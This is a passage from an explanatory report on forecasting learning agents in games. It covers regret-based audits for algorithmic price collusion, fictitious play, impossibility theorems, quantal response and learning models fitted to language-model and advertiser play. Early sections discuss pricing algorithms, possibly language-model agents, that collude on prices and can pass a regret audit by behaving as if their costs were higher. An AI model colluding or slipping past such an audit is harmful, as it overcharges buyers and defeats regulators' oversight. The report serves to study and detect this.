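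The auditor doesn't need rivals' prices or costs, whereas the Bing study needed every advertiser's bids. But sales and price probabilities are private, so a competitor couldn't run the test. The original version also requires the algorithm to have some chance of choosing each possible price in every round. This makes the estimates unbiased but imprecise, because each sale at a price with a 1% chance counts as 100 sales.

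The test may need a lot of data, because collusion can leave very little regret. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20. They would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed, and about 0.60 and 0.66 if they colluded. By the example's demand formula, the first seller earns 0.171 per round by colluding and could earn 0.177 by cutting its price to 0.52, so its regret is about 0.006. Suppose one buyer arrives per round and the seller charges 0.52 in a tenth of the rounds. Estimating the profit at that price with a standard error of 0.003, half the regret, would then take about 80,000 rounds.

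The 2025 refinement by Hartline and colleagues no longer requires the seller to try every price. For prices the seller never charges, the auditor assumes whatever sales would make the seller's regret highest while still fitting the data. In the example above, if demand never rises with price, a price of $9 could have sold at most 600 units, so the auditor assumes 600. The seller can still pass if its regret is low even under these assumptions. The auditor can also estimate the price probabilities from how often the seller charged each price over a short period, provided the algorithm changes slowly. Both changes would help with a language model, which may always give the same price in a given situation and doesn't normally report probabilities.

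Hartline and colleagues use swap regret because external regret can miss collusion. They construct a market in which one seller manipulates a rival that runs a common type of no-regret algorithm. Both sellers charge more than the competitive price in a constant fraction of rounds, yet their external regret goes to zero. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that agents without external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a standard model of two competing sellers. It also proves that agents without swap regret learn to avoid actions that are always worse than some alternative. Park and colleagues measured only external regret, so their results don't show that language models would meet the stricter standard of low swap regret.

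A seller can also pass the test by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. In the two-seller example, a unit cost of about 0.26 instead of 0.10 would make the collusive price of 0.60 the first seller's best choice. A seller can do this without intending to deceive. The Q-learning sellers mentioned above used their true costs, yet the test found high regret only when the auditor allowed a narrow range of costs around the true one, and low regret when the range extended far above it. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the market. A forecaster inferring a rival's costs from its prices has the same difficulty, because prices alone may not be enough to tell a competitive seller with high costs from a colluding seller with low ones.

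## Why does an equilibrium fit fail while agents are still learning?

Low regret limits how much an agent loses on average over a long record, but hardly restricts any single move. Two agents can have almost no regret, and average frequencies of play very close to an equilibrium, even when that equilibrium is useless for predicting either agent's next move.

### Two learners in matching pennies

Fictitious play, one of the oldest models of learning in games, shows how this can happen. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) interprets this as assuming that the opponent uses the same mixed strategy in every round.

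Suppose two such players meet in matching pennies. Matcher wins a point from Mismatcher if the coins show the same side, and loses a point otherwise. The players need some initial counts before they have seen any moves. Let Matcher start with 1.5 heads and 2 tails for Mismatcher, and let Mismatcher start with 2 heads and 1.5 tails for Matcher. In round 1, Matcher expects tails and plays tails, while Mismatcher expects heads and also plays tails. Mismatcher has now counted more tails than heads, so it switches to heads. The first 21 rounds go as follows:

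| Rounds | Matcher | Mismatcher | Winner | Matcher's heads so far | Mismatcher's heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | tails | Matcher | 0% | 0% |
| 2–3 | tails | heads | Mismatcher | 0% | 67% |
| 4–6 | heads | heads | Matcher | 50% | 83% |
| 7–10 | heads | tails | Mismatcher | 70% | 50% |
| 11–15 | tails | tails | Matcher | 47% | 33% |
| 16–21 | tails | heads | Mismatcher | 33% | 52% |

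Each pair of moves always lasts one round longer than the pair before it. Matcher's runs last 3, 7, 11 and 15 rounds. They lengthen because a larger count takes longer to overturn, but they become shorter relative to the whole record. Around round 10,000 a run lasts about 280 rounds, yet each player's share of heads stays within one percentage point of 50%. The shares of the four combinations of moves also approach a quarter each, as in the Nash equilibrium. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) restates Julia Robinson's 1951 proven result that the average strategies in fictitious play approach a solution in every two-player zero-sum game.

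The equilibrium therefore describes average play very well. It also lets an observer recover an unknown payoff, such as what Matcher earns when both coins show heads. If Mismatcher's share of heads is h and the observer assumes that Matcher is indifferent between heads and tails, the estimated payoff is 2/h − 3. The estimate is 0.82 after 21 rounds and between 0.94 and 1.06 around round 10,000. The true value is 1.

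The equilibrium forecast of the next move has an average log score of −0.693, the same as a coin flip. QRE makes the same forecast at any λ, and the constant-rate baseline soon comes close to it. A forecaster who predicts with probability 0.9 that Matcher will repeat its last action scores −0.325 over rounds 2 to 21. Over the first 10,000 rounds, a probability of 0.99 would score −0.042. An equilibrium model that ties with the constant-rate baseline may therefore miss nearly everything predictable about an agent.

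Both players also have low regret, at 0.007 points per round each after 9,870 rounds. This results from the pairing and is not guaranteed. Hartline notes that the one-player version of fictitious play has high regret against some sequences of payoffs, as does any rule that never randomises.

In other games, even the frequencies don't settle. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* describes a variation on rock-paper-scissors that Lloyd Shapley found in 1964, in which fictitious play never converges to a Nash equilibrium. *On the Approximation Performance of Fictitious Play in Finite Games* (2011) discusses games in which the runs grow in geometric progression. Each run then makes up a substantial share of the whole record, however long play lasts, so the frequencies keep swinging. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) covers examples with repeating cycles and one with chaos. *Zero-Sum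 Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) proves that even in some zero-sum games, the frequencies never settle on a single point.

### How play can be chaotic without regret

Agents with a guarantee of low regret can keep changing their strategies just as much. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues proved in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (July 2026) that average play can approach a correlated equilibrium at the best possible rate while the agents' strategies move chaotically. Chaos means that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially, so long-range forecasts fail.

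Their agents follow the replicator dynamic, a continuous-time version of exponential weights. Suppose an agent with two actions plays the first with probability p, and that this action currently pays Δ more than the second. Then p changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ.

The agent's regret for not always playing the first action grows at the rate (1 − p)Δ, because it plays the second action with probability 1 − p and loses Δ when it does. By the equation above, (1 − p)Δ is also the rate at which ln p changes. Adding up from time 0 to time T gives a total regret of

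ln p(T) − ln p(0) ≤ ln(1/p(0)).

An agent that starts with p = 0.3 therefore has a total regret of at most ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 and an average regret of at most 1.20/T. The same argument works for the second action. Only the starting and final probabilities appear in the formula, so the bound holds whether p settles, cycles or moves chaotically in between.

With two actions, the only possible swaps are from the first to the second and from the second to the first. External regret covers the same deviations, so agents with low external regret also have low swap regret, and their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. With three or more actions, low external regret does not guarantee low swap regret. Piliouras and colleagues note that replicator dynamics in rock-paper-scissors have the first but not the second.

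The chaotic example has six agents with two actions each, and each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from games with individual opponents. The six agents form two copies of a three-agent system already known to be chaotic, and each agent starts with the same probabilities as its counterpart in the other copy. Every agent's average strategy then converges to its Nash equilibrium strategy.

This exact symmetry would almost never occur by chance, so the chaos itself has limited practical importance. But when Piliouras and colleagues added tiny asymmetries in simulations, the agents still didn't settle at the equilibrium. They moved into simpler cycles, and which one they reached depended on the precise asymmetry.

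The same paper shows a different weakness of coarse correlated equilibrium. Agents can approach one quickly while playing strictly dominated actions in every round, meaning that some other action always has a higher payoff. The modified rock-paper-scissors game from Hartline's review, in which both players lose 6 points for a tie, helps to explain how. Suppose each player also has a second version of every move, which works identically but scores 1 point less. Suppose also that the players use only these lower-scoring versions, never tie, and play the six other combinations equally often. Each player then averages −1 point per round. A player who always chose ordinary rock would tie in a third of the rounds and average (1 − 1 − 6)/3 = −2. No fixed action does better than −1, so neither player has external regret, even though every move they play is strictly dominated.

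The players avoid ties by coordinating their penalized moves. A player who switched to one fixed move would lose that coordination, so external regret stays low. Swap regret reveals the problem, because replacing each penalized move with its unpenalized version would gain a point per round. A forecaster who assumes only low external regret therefore can't rule out even dominated actions.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

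Three theorems, each under different assumptions, show limits on how reliably even better learning rules than these can lead to a Nash equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rules for adjusting strategies in continuous time reach a stable Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium. A player's rule is uncoupled if it depends only on the player's own payoffs and everyone's current strategies. An equilibrium is stable if small disturbances die away.

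Their second example has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. In the basic version, everyone plays each action half the time in equilibrium. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1's equilibrium probability must move from 1/2 to some nearby value y, while the other two stay at 1/2.
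2. If the rules always lead to equilibrium, player 1 must stay at y in the changed game once the others are at 1/2.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also keep player 1 at y in the basic game.
4. This holds for every y near 1/2, so nothing pulls player 1 back to 1/2 after a small disturbance. By symmetry, the same is true of players 2 and 3.
5. For small disturbances to die away, at least one player would have to feel such a pull, because the three pulls together determine whether disturbances shrink overall. The equilibrium is therefore not stable.

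The matrix that governs small disturbances has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible if their sum is zero.

The theorem doesn't rule out uncoupled rules that reach correlated equilibria, or that reach Nash equilibria in special classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no player randomises, in any game that has one. The search may be slow, though. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in some games with n players and two actions each, any uncoupled procedure needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with n to get within a fixed distance of a Nash equilibrium.

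The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young asked instead whether players can learn to predict each other. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), two players repeatedly play matching pennies for prizes such as an ice cream cone or a milkshake, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. If one player is sure to choose heads, an opponent who predicts well will foresee this and also make a definite choice. But no pair of definite choices is best for both players, so at least one must randomise if both are to predict well. A perfectly rational player randomises only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff, which has probability zero if tastes vary continuously.

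The full theorem covers two-player zero-sum games whose equilibria use every action. The payoffs are changed by small random amounts, and each player learns only the changes to its own payoffs. The theorem allows any beliefs, any way of learning from past moves, and players who plan ahead. For almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. A player learns to predict if its forecast probabilities approach the opponent's actual probabilities, apart from errors that become rare.

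The players in the table fail in this way. Each eventually expects heads about half the time, even though the other's next move is certain. Each believes the other plays a fixed mixed strategy, but this is never true, because both play long runs of a single action. Kang's convergence theorem avoided this problem by assuming that each agent's list of possible strategies includes the opponent's true one. Foster and Young cite John Nachbar's argument that this condition is hard to satisfy in such games.

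Foster and Young say that an outside observer may still find regularities. The observer can use a simple rule such as "expect a repeat" because its forecasts don't influence the players. The theorem also doesn't cover players who make small mistakes, since they can randomise without being exactly indifferent.

The third theorem allows players to use everyone's payoffs. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) study a two-player game with three actions per player, in which the Nash equilibria form a closed loop. They consider any continuous rule that determines the players' next strategies from their current ones, without randomness or memory. Under any such rule, either some starting points don't lead to the loop, or play can move away from it again.

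The reason is geometric. The loop has a hole and the set of all possible strategies doesn't, so a continuous rule can't pull the whole set onto the loop, just as you can't shrink a solid disc onto its rim without tearing it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), a preprint by the same researchers, extends the result to approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than about 0.09 by switching strategies when payoffs range from 0 to 1. The approximate version holds for a range of similar games, while the exact version requires a rare coincidence among the payoffs.

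Most games don't have such coincidences, and for them a suitable rule is to pick one Nash equilibrium and move straight towards it. But the players must find the equilibrium first, which is believed to be intractable in large games. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that any rule that always reaches a Nash equilibrium has steps that are intractable to compute. They prove versions of this for particular kinds of rule, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, but the general conjecture is open.

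An agent built on a language model usually keeps a record of past moves and samples its replies at random, so the first and third theorems don't cover it. It is also unlikely to be perfectly rational in the sense of the second. The three theorems remove the general argument that agents who keep learning must end up at a Nash equilibrium, though they don't show that particular AI agents will fail to settle. A forecaster therefore needs evidence from the game or the log to expect an equilibrium.

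### Games in which learning settles

Nash forecasts work best in potential games. In these games, whenever one player alone changes its action, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Examples include games in which everyone receives the same payoff and standard models of drivers choosing routes. If players take turns making changes that improve their own payoffs, the potential rises each time. It can't rise forever in a finite game, so play stops at a pure Nash equilibrium.

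Learning algorithms that update simultaneously need a more careful proof. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) studies two related no-regret algorithms. Regret matching plays each action with probability proportional to the regret accumulated for not playing it, and ignores actions whose total is negative. Regret matching+ does the same but resets negative totals to zero. The paper proves that regret matching+ gets within ε of a Nash equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows no faster than 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies this bound by 16.

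Plain regret matching can take exponentially long to reach a Nash equilibrium in the same class of games, even when two players have identical payoffs, although its average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly. A good action may have such negative cumulative regret that the algorithm does not play it for an enormous number of rounds. Play that has barely changed for a long time may therefore still be far from a Nash equilibrium. A count of recent moves would predict play well during such a stall, but the Nash equilibrium would not.

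Convergence can also depend on how strongly agents react. Piliouras and colleagues analyse a large population choosing between two identical roads, which is again a potential game. In the simplest case, where travel time is proportional to traffic, drivers follow a form of exponential weights with an effective step size a, which grows with the learning rate and the size of the population. Traffic settles at 50% on each road if a is below 4 and alternates between two states if a is above 4. At a = 5, the first road carries about 86% of the traffic in one round and 14% in the next. Its average share is still 50%, but an equilibrium forecast for a randomly chosen driver scores −0.693, compared with about −0.41 for a forecast that follows the alternation.

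In two-player zero-sum games, some algorithms converge in their actual strategies and not just on average. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* lists several, including optimistic mirror descent and the extra-gradient method. Ordinary exponential weights tends to circle the equilibrium because each player reacts to what the other has already done. An optimistic algorithm gives extra weight to the latest payoffs as a guess at the next ones, so it reacts earlier, which damps the circling. Once two such agents have settled in matching pennies, each chooses heads or tails with probability 0.5 in every round. The equilibrium score of −0.693 is then the best anyone can achieve.

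### When learning limits precision

McKelvey and Palfrey expected players to estimate payoffs more precisely as they gained experience, so that λ would rise. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2025) argues that precision can keep rising only while play is stable enough to learn from. In some games, sharper responses make play unstable, which prevents further gains.

This idea lets an analyst predict λ instead of fitting it. The analyst raises λ slowly from 0. At each value, the analyst disturbs the QRE slightly and lets both players repeatedly give logit responses to each other's latest probabilities. The search stops when the disturbance no longer dies away.

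In Game 1, where q is the probability of Up and p the probability of Left, a small change in p changes Row's response by 11λq(1 − q) times as much. A small change in q changes Column's response by 11λp(1 − p) times as much, in the opposite direction. Disturbances die away if the product of the two factors is below 1:

121λ² · p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) < 1.

This holds until λ reaches about 0.85, where the QRE gives Up a probability of 0.050 and Left a probability of 0.594. The fitted value for Selten and Chmura's games, 1.05, is above that limit, which is why feeding each answer back into the equations led away from the solution.

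This method has no free parameter and uses no data on how people played. It misses the observed frequency of Left by 10 percentage points, about twice the error of QRE with the fitted λ but less than half that of Nash equilibrium. For Up, its error is about 3 points, slightly less than with the fitted λ but more than with Nash. That is a respectable result, though for only one game. Compte tests the idea on several classic games in which people depart from Nash equilibrium and finds the predictions consistent with the data in all but one variant.

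The method also avoids two problems with an ordinary fitted λ. Multiplying all payoffs by ten divides the limiting λ by ten, so the forecast doesn't change. The limit also differs between games, so we have no reason to expect a λ from one game to work in another. But the limit depends on how players adjust. Compte notes that more gradual adjustment would make play more stable and bring the prediction closer to Nash. The theory also requires agents to become more precise with experience, and some of the language models in the previous section showed little sign of this.

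### How pooling biases λ

If λ changes during a record, a single fit to the whole record may give a value that describes no part of it. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which always earns 1 point more than the other. Its λ is 0.5 for the first 100 rounds and 3 for the next 100.

| | True λ | Rate of better action |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 rounds | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| Second 100 rounds | 3 | 95.3% |
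| All 200 rounds, fitted together | 1.31 | 78.7% |

The fitted λ is 1.31, well below the average of the two true values, 1.75. As the rate of choosing the better action nears 100%, each increase in λ raises it by less, so the precise phase influences the average rate less than the noisy phase does. The usual 95% interval for the pooled estimate is about 0.97 to 1.65, which excludes both true values. A longer record split evenly between the same two phases would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 1.31.

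A prediction of the next move should reflect how the agent behaves now. If its λ stays at 3, the pooled model scores −0.301 per move, compared with −0.191 for a model fitted only to the second half.

The estimate can be wrong even if the agent itself never changes, because its opponent may be learning. Take the Column player from the start, who plays Left 90% of the time in the first 100 periods of Game 1 and 46% in the second 100. Suppose Row notices the change at once and always responds with λ = 1.05. Up is worse than Down by only 0.10 points in the first half but by 4.94 in the second, so Row plays Up 47.4% of the time and then 0.6%. Over the whole record, Row plays Up 24.0% of the time and Column plays Left 68% of the time. At that average rate of Left, Up is 2.52 points worse than Down. The plug-in method therefore gives

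λ = ln(0.760/0.240)/2.52 ≈ 0.46,

less than half the true value. A forecaster would conclude that Row is careless, when Row is responding to changes that the averages hide. Calculating the payoff gap separately in each half would recover 1.05.

Pooling can also raise the estimated λ or make it negative. Suppose an agent has a constant λ of 1. Its first action is 1 point better than its second for three quarters of the record and 2.9 points worse for the rest. On average the first action is only 0.025 points better, but the agent chooses it 56% of the time, which implies a λ of about 9.9. If the first action is instead 3.1 points worse in the last quarter, it is 0.025 points worse on average. The agent still chooses it 56% of the time, so the implied λ is about −9.5. Changing play is one possible explanation for the negative λ implied by Column's choices in the session from Game 1, though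 the session's totals can't confirm it.

Fitting λ to successive blocks of the log would reveal many such changes, but Turocy's simulations showed that short blocks give noisy estimates. With blocks of 50 plays, a forecaster could easily mistake sampling noise for learning, or miss a real doubling of λ.

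## Do models of learning predict better than models of equilibrium?

Models of learning usually predict an agent's next move better than equilibrium models do, because they use the order of past events. They beat equilibrium forecasts for language models playing rock-paper-scissors, and they beat best-response forecasts for bidders in real advertising auctions. Their advantage over methods that extrapolate from past play is smaller, and in the auctions it appeared only when market conditions changed.

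### How to fit a model of learning

A learning model keeps a running summary of the game so far, called its state. After each round, an update rule revises the state, and a choice rule turns the new state into a probability for each possible next move. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, write both steps as one function, which we can call F:

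(pₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) = F(aₜ, oₜ, rₜ, hₜ, θ).

Here aₜ and oₜ are the agent's and the opponent's moves in round t, rₜ is the agent's payoff, hₜ is the state, and θ is a list of parameters. The output pₜ₊₁ is the forecast for the next round.

To fit θ, the forecaster runs the model through a recorded game one round at a time, noting the probability it assigns to each move before seeing that move, and picks the θ with the highest sum of log probabilities. The learning model's likelihood depends on the order of the moves, while the likelihood of a QRE depends only on how often each action occurred.

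Economists often use a learning model called experience-weighted attraction (EWA). In *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, Camerer and Ho (1999) built it from two older ideas. In reinforcement learning, players repeat actions that have worked well. In belief learning, players respond to how often the opponent has chosen each action, as in fictitious play. Belief learners also learn from actions they didn't take, because they can work out what those actions would have earned.

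The state in EWA is a score for each action, called its attraction A, and a number N that measures accumulated experience. After each round,

Nₜ = ρNₜ₋₁ + 1 and Aₜ(j) = [φNₜ₋₁Aₜ₋₁(j) + w(j)·u(j, oₜ)] / Nₜ,

where u(j, oₜ) is what action j earns against the opponent's actual move. The weight w(j) is 1 for the action the agent played and δ for the others. The parameters φ and ρ control how quickly old attractions and old experience fade. (These meanings of δ and ρ apply only in this section.) The choice rule is the logit rule with attractions in place of expected payoffs, so the probability of action j is proportional to e^(βA(j)). The parameter β does the same job as λ in a QRE.

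For example, suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors earns 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. All attractions start at zero, N starts at 1, φ and ρ are both 0.9, and β is 1. The agent plays rock and loses to paper. N becomes 1.9, and with δ = 0.5 the attraction of scissors becomes 0.5 × 3/1.9 = 0.79. The table shows the forecast for the next round with three values of δ.

| | Payoff against paper | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
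|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Paper | 0 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Scissors | 3 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With δ = 0, the agent learns only that rock did badly, while with δ = 1 it also gives full weight to the win it would have had with scissors. If the agent plays scissors next, the model with δ = 0.5 scores ln 0.58 = −0.54, compared with −1.10 for a uniform forecast.

When δ, φ and ρ are all 1 and β is very large, EWA becomes fictitious play. With the right starting attractions, it would predict nearly every move of the two matching pennies players from the previous section. The equilibrium forecast for those players was no better than a coin flip.

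Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to part of three data sets from experiments with people and used it to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were usually around 0.5, and those of φ were between about 0.8 and 1. EWA generally did better than pure reinforcement and pure belief learning, though belief learning did better in some constant-sum games.

EWA can still predict equilibrium play. *Towards a taxonomy* (2021) analyses when EWA players settle at a Nash equilibrium, when they settle elsewhere, and when they cycle or behave chaotically indefinitely. A forecaster who fits EWA can therefore run the model forward to see whether play should settle, instead of assuming that it has.

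### Language models against rock-paper-scissors bots

Wang and colleagues tested learning models on four language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B. Each language model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots, for a total of 90,000 choices. The prompt listed all previous rounds. For comparison, the researchers used 129,087 choices by 411 people who had played the same bots in an earlier experiment.

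The payoffs were those in the example above. If the opponent plays each move a third of the time, every move earns (3 + 0 − 1)/3 = 2/3 on average. Uniform play is therefore the Nash equilibrium and, as in ordinary matching pennies, also a logit QRE at every λ. The path of QREs that starts from λ = 0 stays at uniform play, so fitting a QRE to these games would give the same forecast as assuming Nash equilibrium.

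Wang and colleagues compared this forecast with three others. The first came from an extended form of EWA that keeps separate attractions for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds, so it can represent habits such as switching to paper after losing with rock. It also keeps attractions for the opponent and uses them to forecast the opponent's next move. The second came from a recurrent neural network, which processes the moves in order and has no built-in assumptions about strategy. The third came from a set of short programs written by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and the system keeps those that score well. Each program could have at most ten fitted parameters, and the search rewarded both simplicity and accuracy.

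AlphaEvolve used half of the games to search for programs. Wang and colleagues then divided the other half in two, fitted each model's parameters to one part and scored its forecasts on the other, then swapped the parts and repeated the process. They scored forecasts by normalised likelihood, a kind of average of the probabilities a forecast gave to the moves that occurred. Higher scores are better, and the equilibrium forecast always scores 0.333.

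All three alternatives predicted every group of players substantially better than equilibrium did. The AlphaEvolve programs beat extended EWA for all four language models and for people. They also beat the neural network for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1, and matched it for GPT OSS 120B and people.

The choice of learning model also mattered. For each type of player, Wang and colleagues took the simplest program that did nearly as well as the best, refitted its parameters to the other players' moves, and tested how well it predicted those moves. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves, as reported in *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study. The last column gives the logarithm of the likelihood, for comparison with the log scores in earlier sections.

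| Forecast of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves | Likelihood | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Program found for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.507 | −0.679 |
| Program found for Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.507 | −0.679 |
| Program found for GPT-5.1 | 0.506 | −0.681 |
| Program found for people | 0.476 | −0.742 |
| Program found for GPT OSS 120B | 0.403 | −0.909 |
| Nash equilibrium or logit QRE | 0.333 | −1.099 |

Even the least suitable program beat equilibrium, but more than half of the possible improvement depended on using a program with the right structure.

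The programs differ mainly in how much of the opponent's history they use. Those for people and GPT OSS 120B track only how often the opponent has played each move. The Gemini programs track how often the opponent has played each move given its previous move, and the GPT-5.1 program uses the opponent's previous two moves. All the programs for language models also learn from the payoffs of moves the agent didn't make, as EWA does when δ is above zero, but the program for people doesn't.

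Wang and colleagues treat the programs only as hypotheses about how the players chose. For forecasting, it matters more whether a program still predicts well when conditions change. When Wang and colleagues multiplied all payoffs by ten, the likelihood for the Gemini 2.5 Flash program fell only from 0.491 to 0.462.

The opponents were bots, however, which probably made the language models easier to predict. Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, and the simplest cycled through rock, paper and scissors. An agent that has noticed this cycle will play paper, scissors and rock in turn, so its next move is nearly certain from its last one. But both players use each move about a third of the time, so even the plug-in version of quantal response, which uses the opponent's observed frequencies, would give each move a probability of one third.

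The other eight bots looked for patterns in the agent's moves and exploited them, which is closer to what a competitor might do. But they also followed fixed procedures, and the scoring games involved the same 15 bots as the fitting games. So we can't tell from these results how well the programs would predict a language model's play against a new opponent, or against another language model that is learning at the same time.

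Wang and colleagues did not include a constant-rate baseline. It would probably also have scored close to 0.333, because the bots' rules treat the three moves alike and give an agent little reason to prefer one overall.

### What the forecaster has to know about the learner

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, June 2025) gives some evidence from play between language models. Six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, played rock-paper-scissors against each other and themselves for 50 rounds per pairing. Beating scissors with rock earned more than the other wins, so the Nash equilibrium was to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time.

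In 63 of 126 records, the model's tendency to repeat or change its move depended significantly on whether it had just won, lost or tied. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six. The same was true of 36 of 90 people. Nash equilibrium and QRE both treat rounds as independent, so neither can represent this dependence.

The models did not always learn to exploit their opponents, though. One bot repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move it had just beaten. People finished an average of 6.4 wins ahead of this bot, but the language models finished 6.4 wins behind it. A forecaster who assumed the models would discover the bot's rule would have predicted their play badly.

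Modelling a statistically significant dependence on past play may also improve a forecast only slightly. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 67 people each play 150 rounds of an inspection game. The people played employees choosing whether to work or shirk, and a program that adapted to their choices played the employer, choosing whether to inspect. The best learning model assumed that people considered how their own choices would influence the program. Its estimated total held-out log-likelihood was 60 points higher (standard error 26) than that of a mixed-equilibrium model with no learning. Over roughly 10,000 choices, that is an improvement of only about 0.006 per choice.

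Sohail and colleagues also fitted these models to the play of language models from several providers. The signs of strategic reasoning differed markedly by provider and model size, and asking a language model to predict its opponent's choice before making its own generally made its reasoning more sophisticated. A learning model that suits one agent may therefore be wrong for another, or for the same agent with a different prompt.

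*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measured how much it helps to know the opponent's learning rule. The opponents were programs playing a repeated two-action game of hide-and-seek, and the researchers could calculate each program's exact probability of choosing each action. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to forecast these probabilities from the history of play. When they also told it the opponent's type and parameters, training reduced its mean squared error from 0.081 to 0.010. A constant forecast of 0.5 had an error of 0.059.

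On a new set of games, leaving out the description of how the opponent learns raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. Additional training in which half of the examples lacked the description reduced the error without it to 0.034, which is still much higher than the error with it. Someone forecasting a rival's agent usually lacks this description, because the log doesn't include it.

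The opponent's current beliefs matter too. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 67% of decisions when it had to rely on the history, and in 96% when Xie and colleagues told it what the opponent currently believed. This comparison covered only 54 decisions, but the difference is large. EWA estimates the corresponding state by running its update rule over the log, so if the rule is wrong, the error carries over from round to round.

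### Predicting bids in real auctions

*Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) studies auctions with money at stake, using two weeks of bids from thousands of advertisers on Bing, averaged by the hour.

They first estimated each advertiser's value per click v with the quantal regret method. Microsoft's data showed how many clicks each possible bid would have brought in each hour and at what cost, so they could then calculate the profit from any bid. Their main model assumes that advertisers use online gradient descent, a no-regret rule that moves the bid a little in the direction that would have raised profit in the last hour:

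next bid = current bid + s × (slope of profit at the current bid).

They chose the step size s that best predicted each advertiser's past bids.

Suppose a click is worth $5 to an advertiser, a bid of b dollars brings 100b/(1 + b) clicks an hour, and each click costs 0.8b dollars. At a bid of $1, the advertiser gets 50 clicks an hour at $0.80 each, and hourly profit rises at a rate of $65 per extra dollar bid. With s = 0.002, the model predicts a next bid of 1 + 0.002 × 65 = $1.13. An advertiser who best-responded to the last hour would immediately raise the bid to $1.69, where profit is highest.

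Noti and Syrgkanis used this best-response forecast to represent the traditional equilibrium approach. They also tested four methods that used only past bids. Three of these, a linear formula, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a small neural network, used the last two bids. The fourth was Prophet, Facebook's forecasting tool. Each method predicted only the next hour in one task and a whole series of hours, without seeing the new bids, in the other.

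To test prediction under stable conditions, they fitted the methods to the first 90% of each advertiser's record and predicted the rest. To test prediction after a change in conditions, they fitted the methods to bids made at night and predicted bids made during the day. For this second test they chose 762 dates on which the advertiser bid significantly more during the day than at night. The table shows the mean absolute error as a percentage of the actual bid, with outliers excluded.

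| Method | Stable: series | Stable: next hour | Shifted: series | Shifted: next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (no-regret) | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Linear formula | 10.7 | 8.0 | 22.1 | 10.4 |
| Random forest | 10.4 | 8.5 | 20.3 | 10.6 |
| Neural network | 11.7 | 8.0 | 22.6 | 9.2 |
| Prophet | 11.4 | 10.1 | 19.1 | 13.3 |
| Best response | 27.4 | 27.4 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

Under stable conditions, gradient descent tied with the best machine-learning methods at predicting the next hour and did slightly worse than the linear formula and random forest at predicting a series. After the shift, it had the lowest error in both tasks. Its advantage was statistically significant except over the neural network and the linear formula in predicting the next hour.

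The best-response forecast was far worse than gradient descent under stable conditions, mainly because it ignores that bids tend to stay close to their previous values. When Noti and Syrgkanis kept the best-response model but added a penalty for moving away from the current bid, its error over a stable series fell from 27.4% to 11.8%. Having the model respond to the average of all past hours instead of just the last one reduced the error only to 23.8%. They did not test a QRE, which assumes noisy responses, so the comparison applies only to exact best responses.

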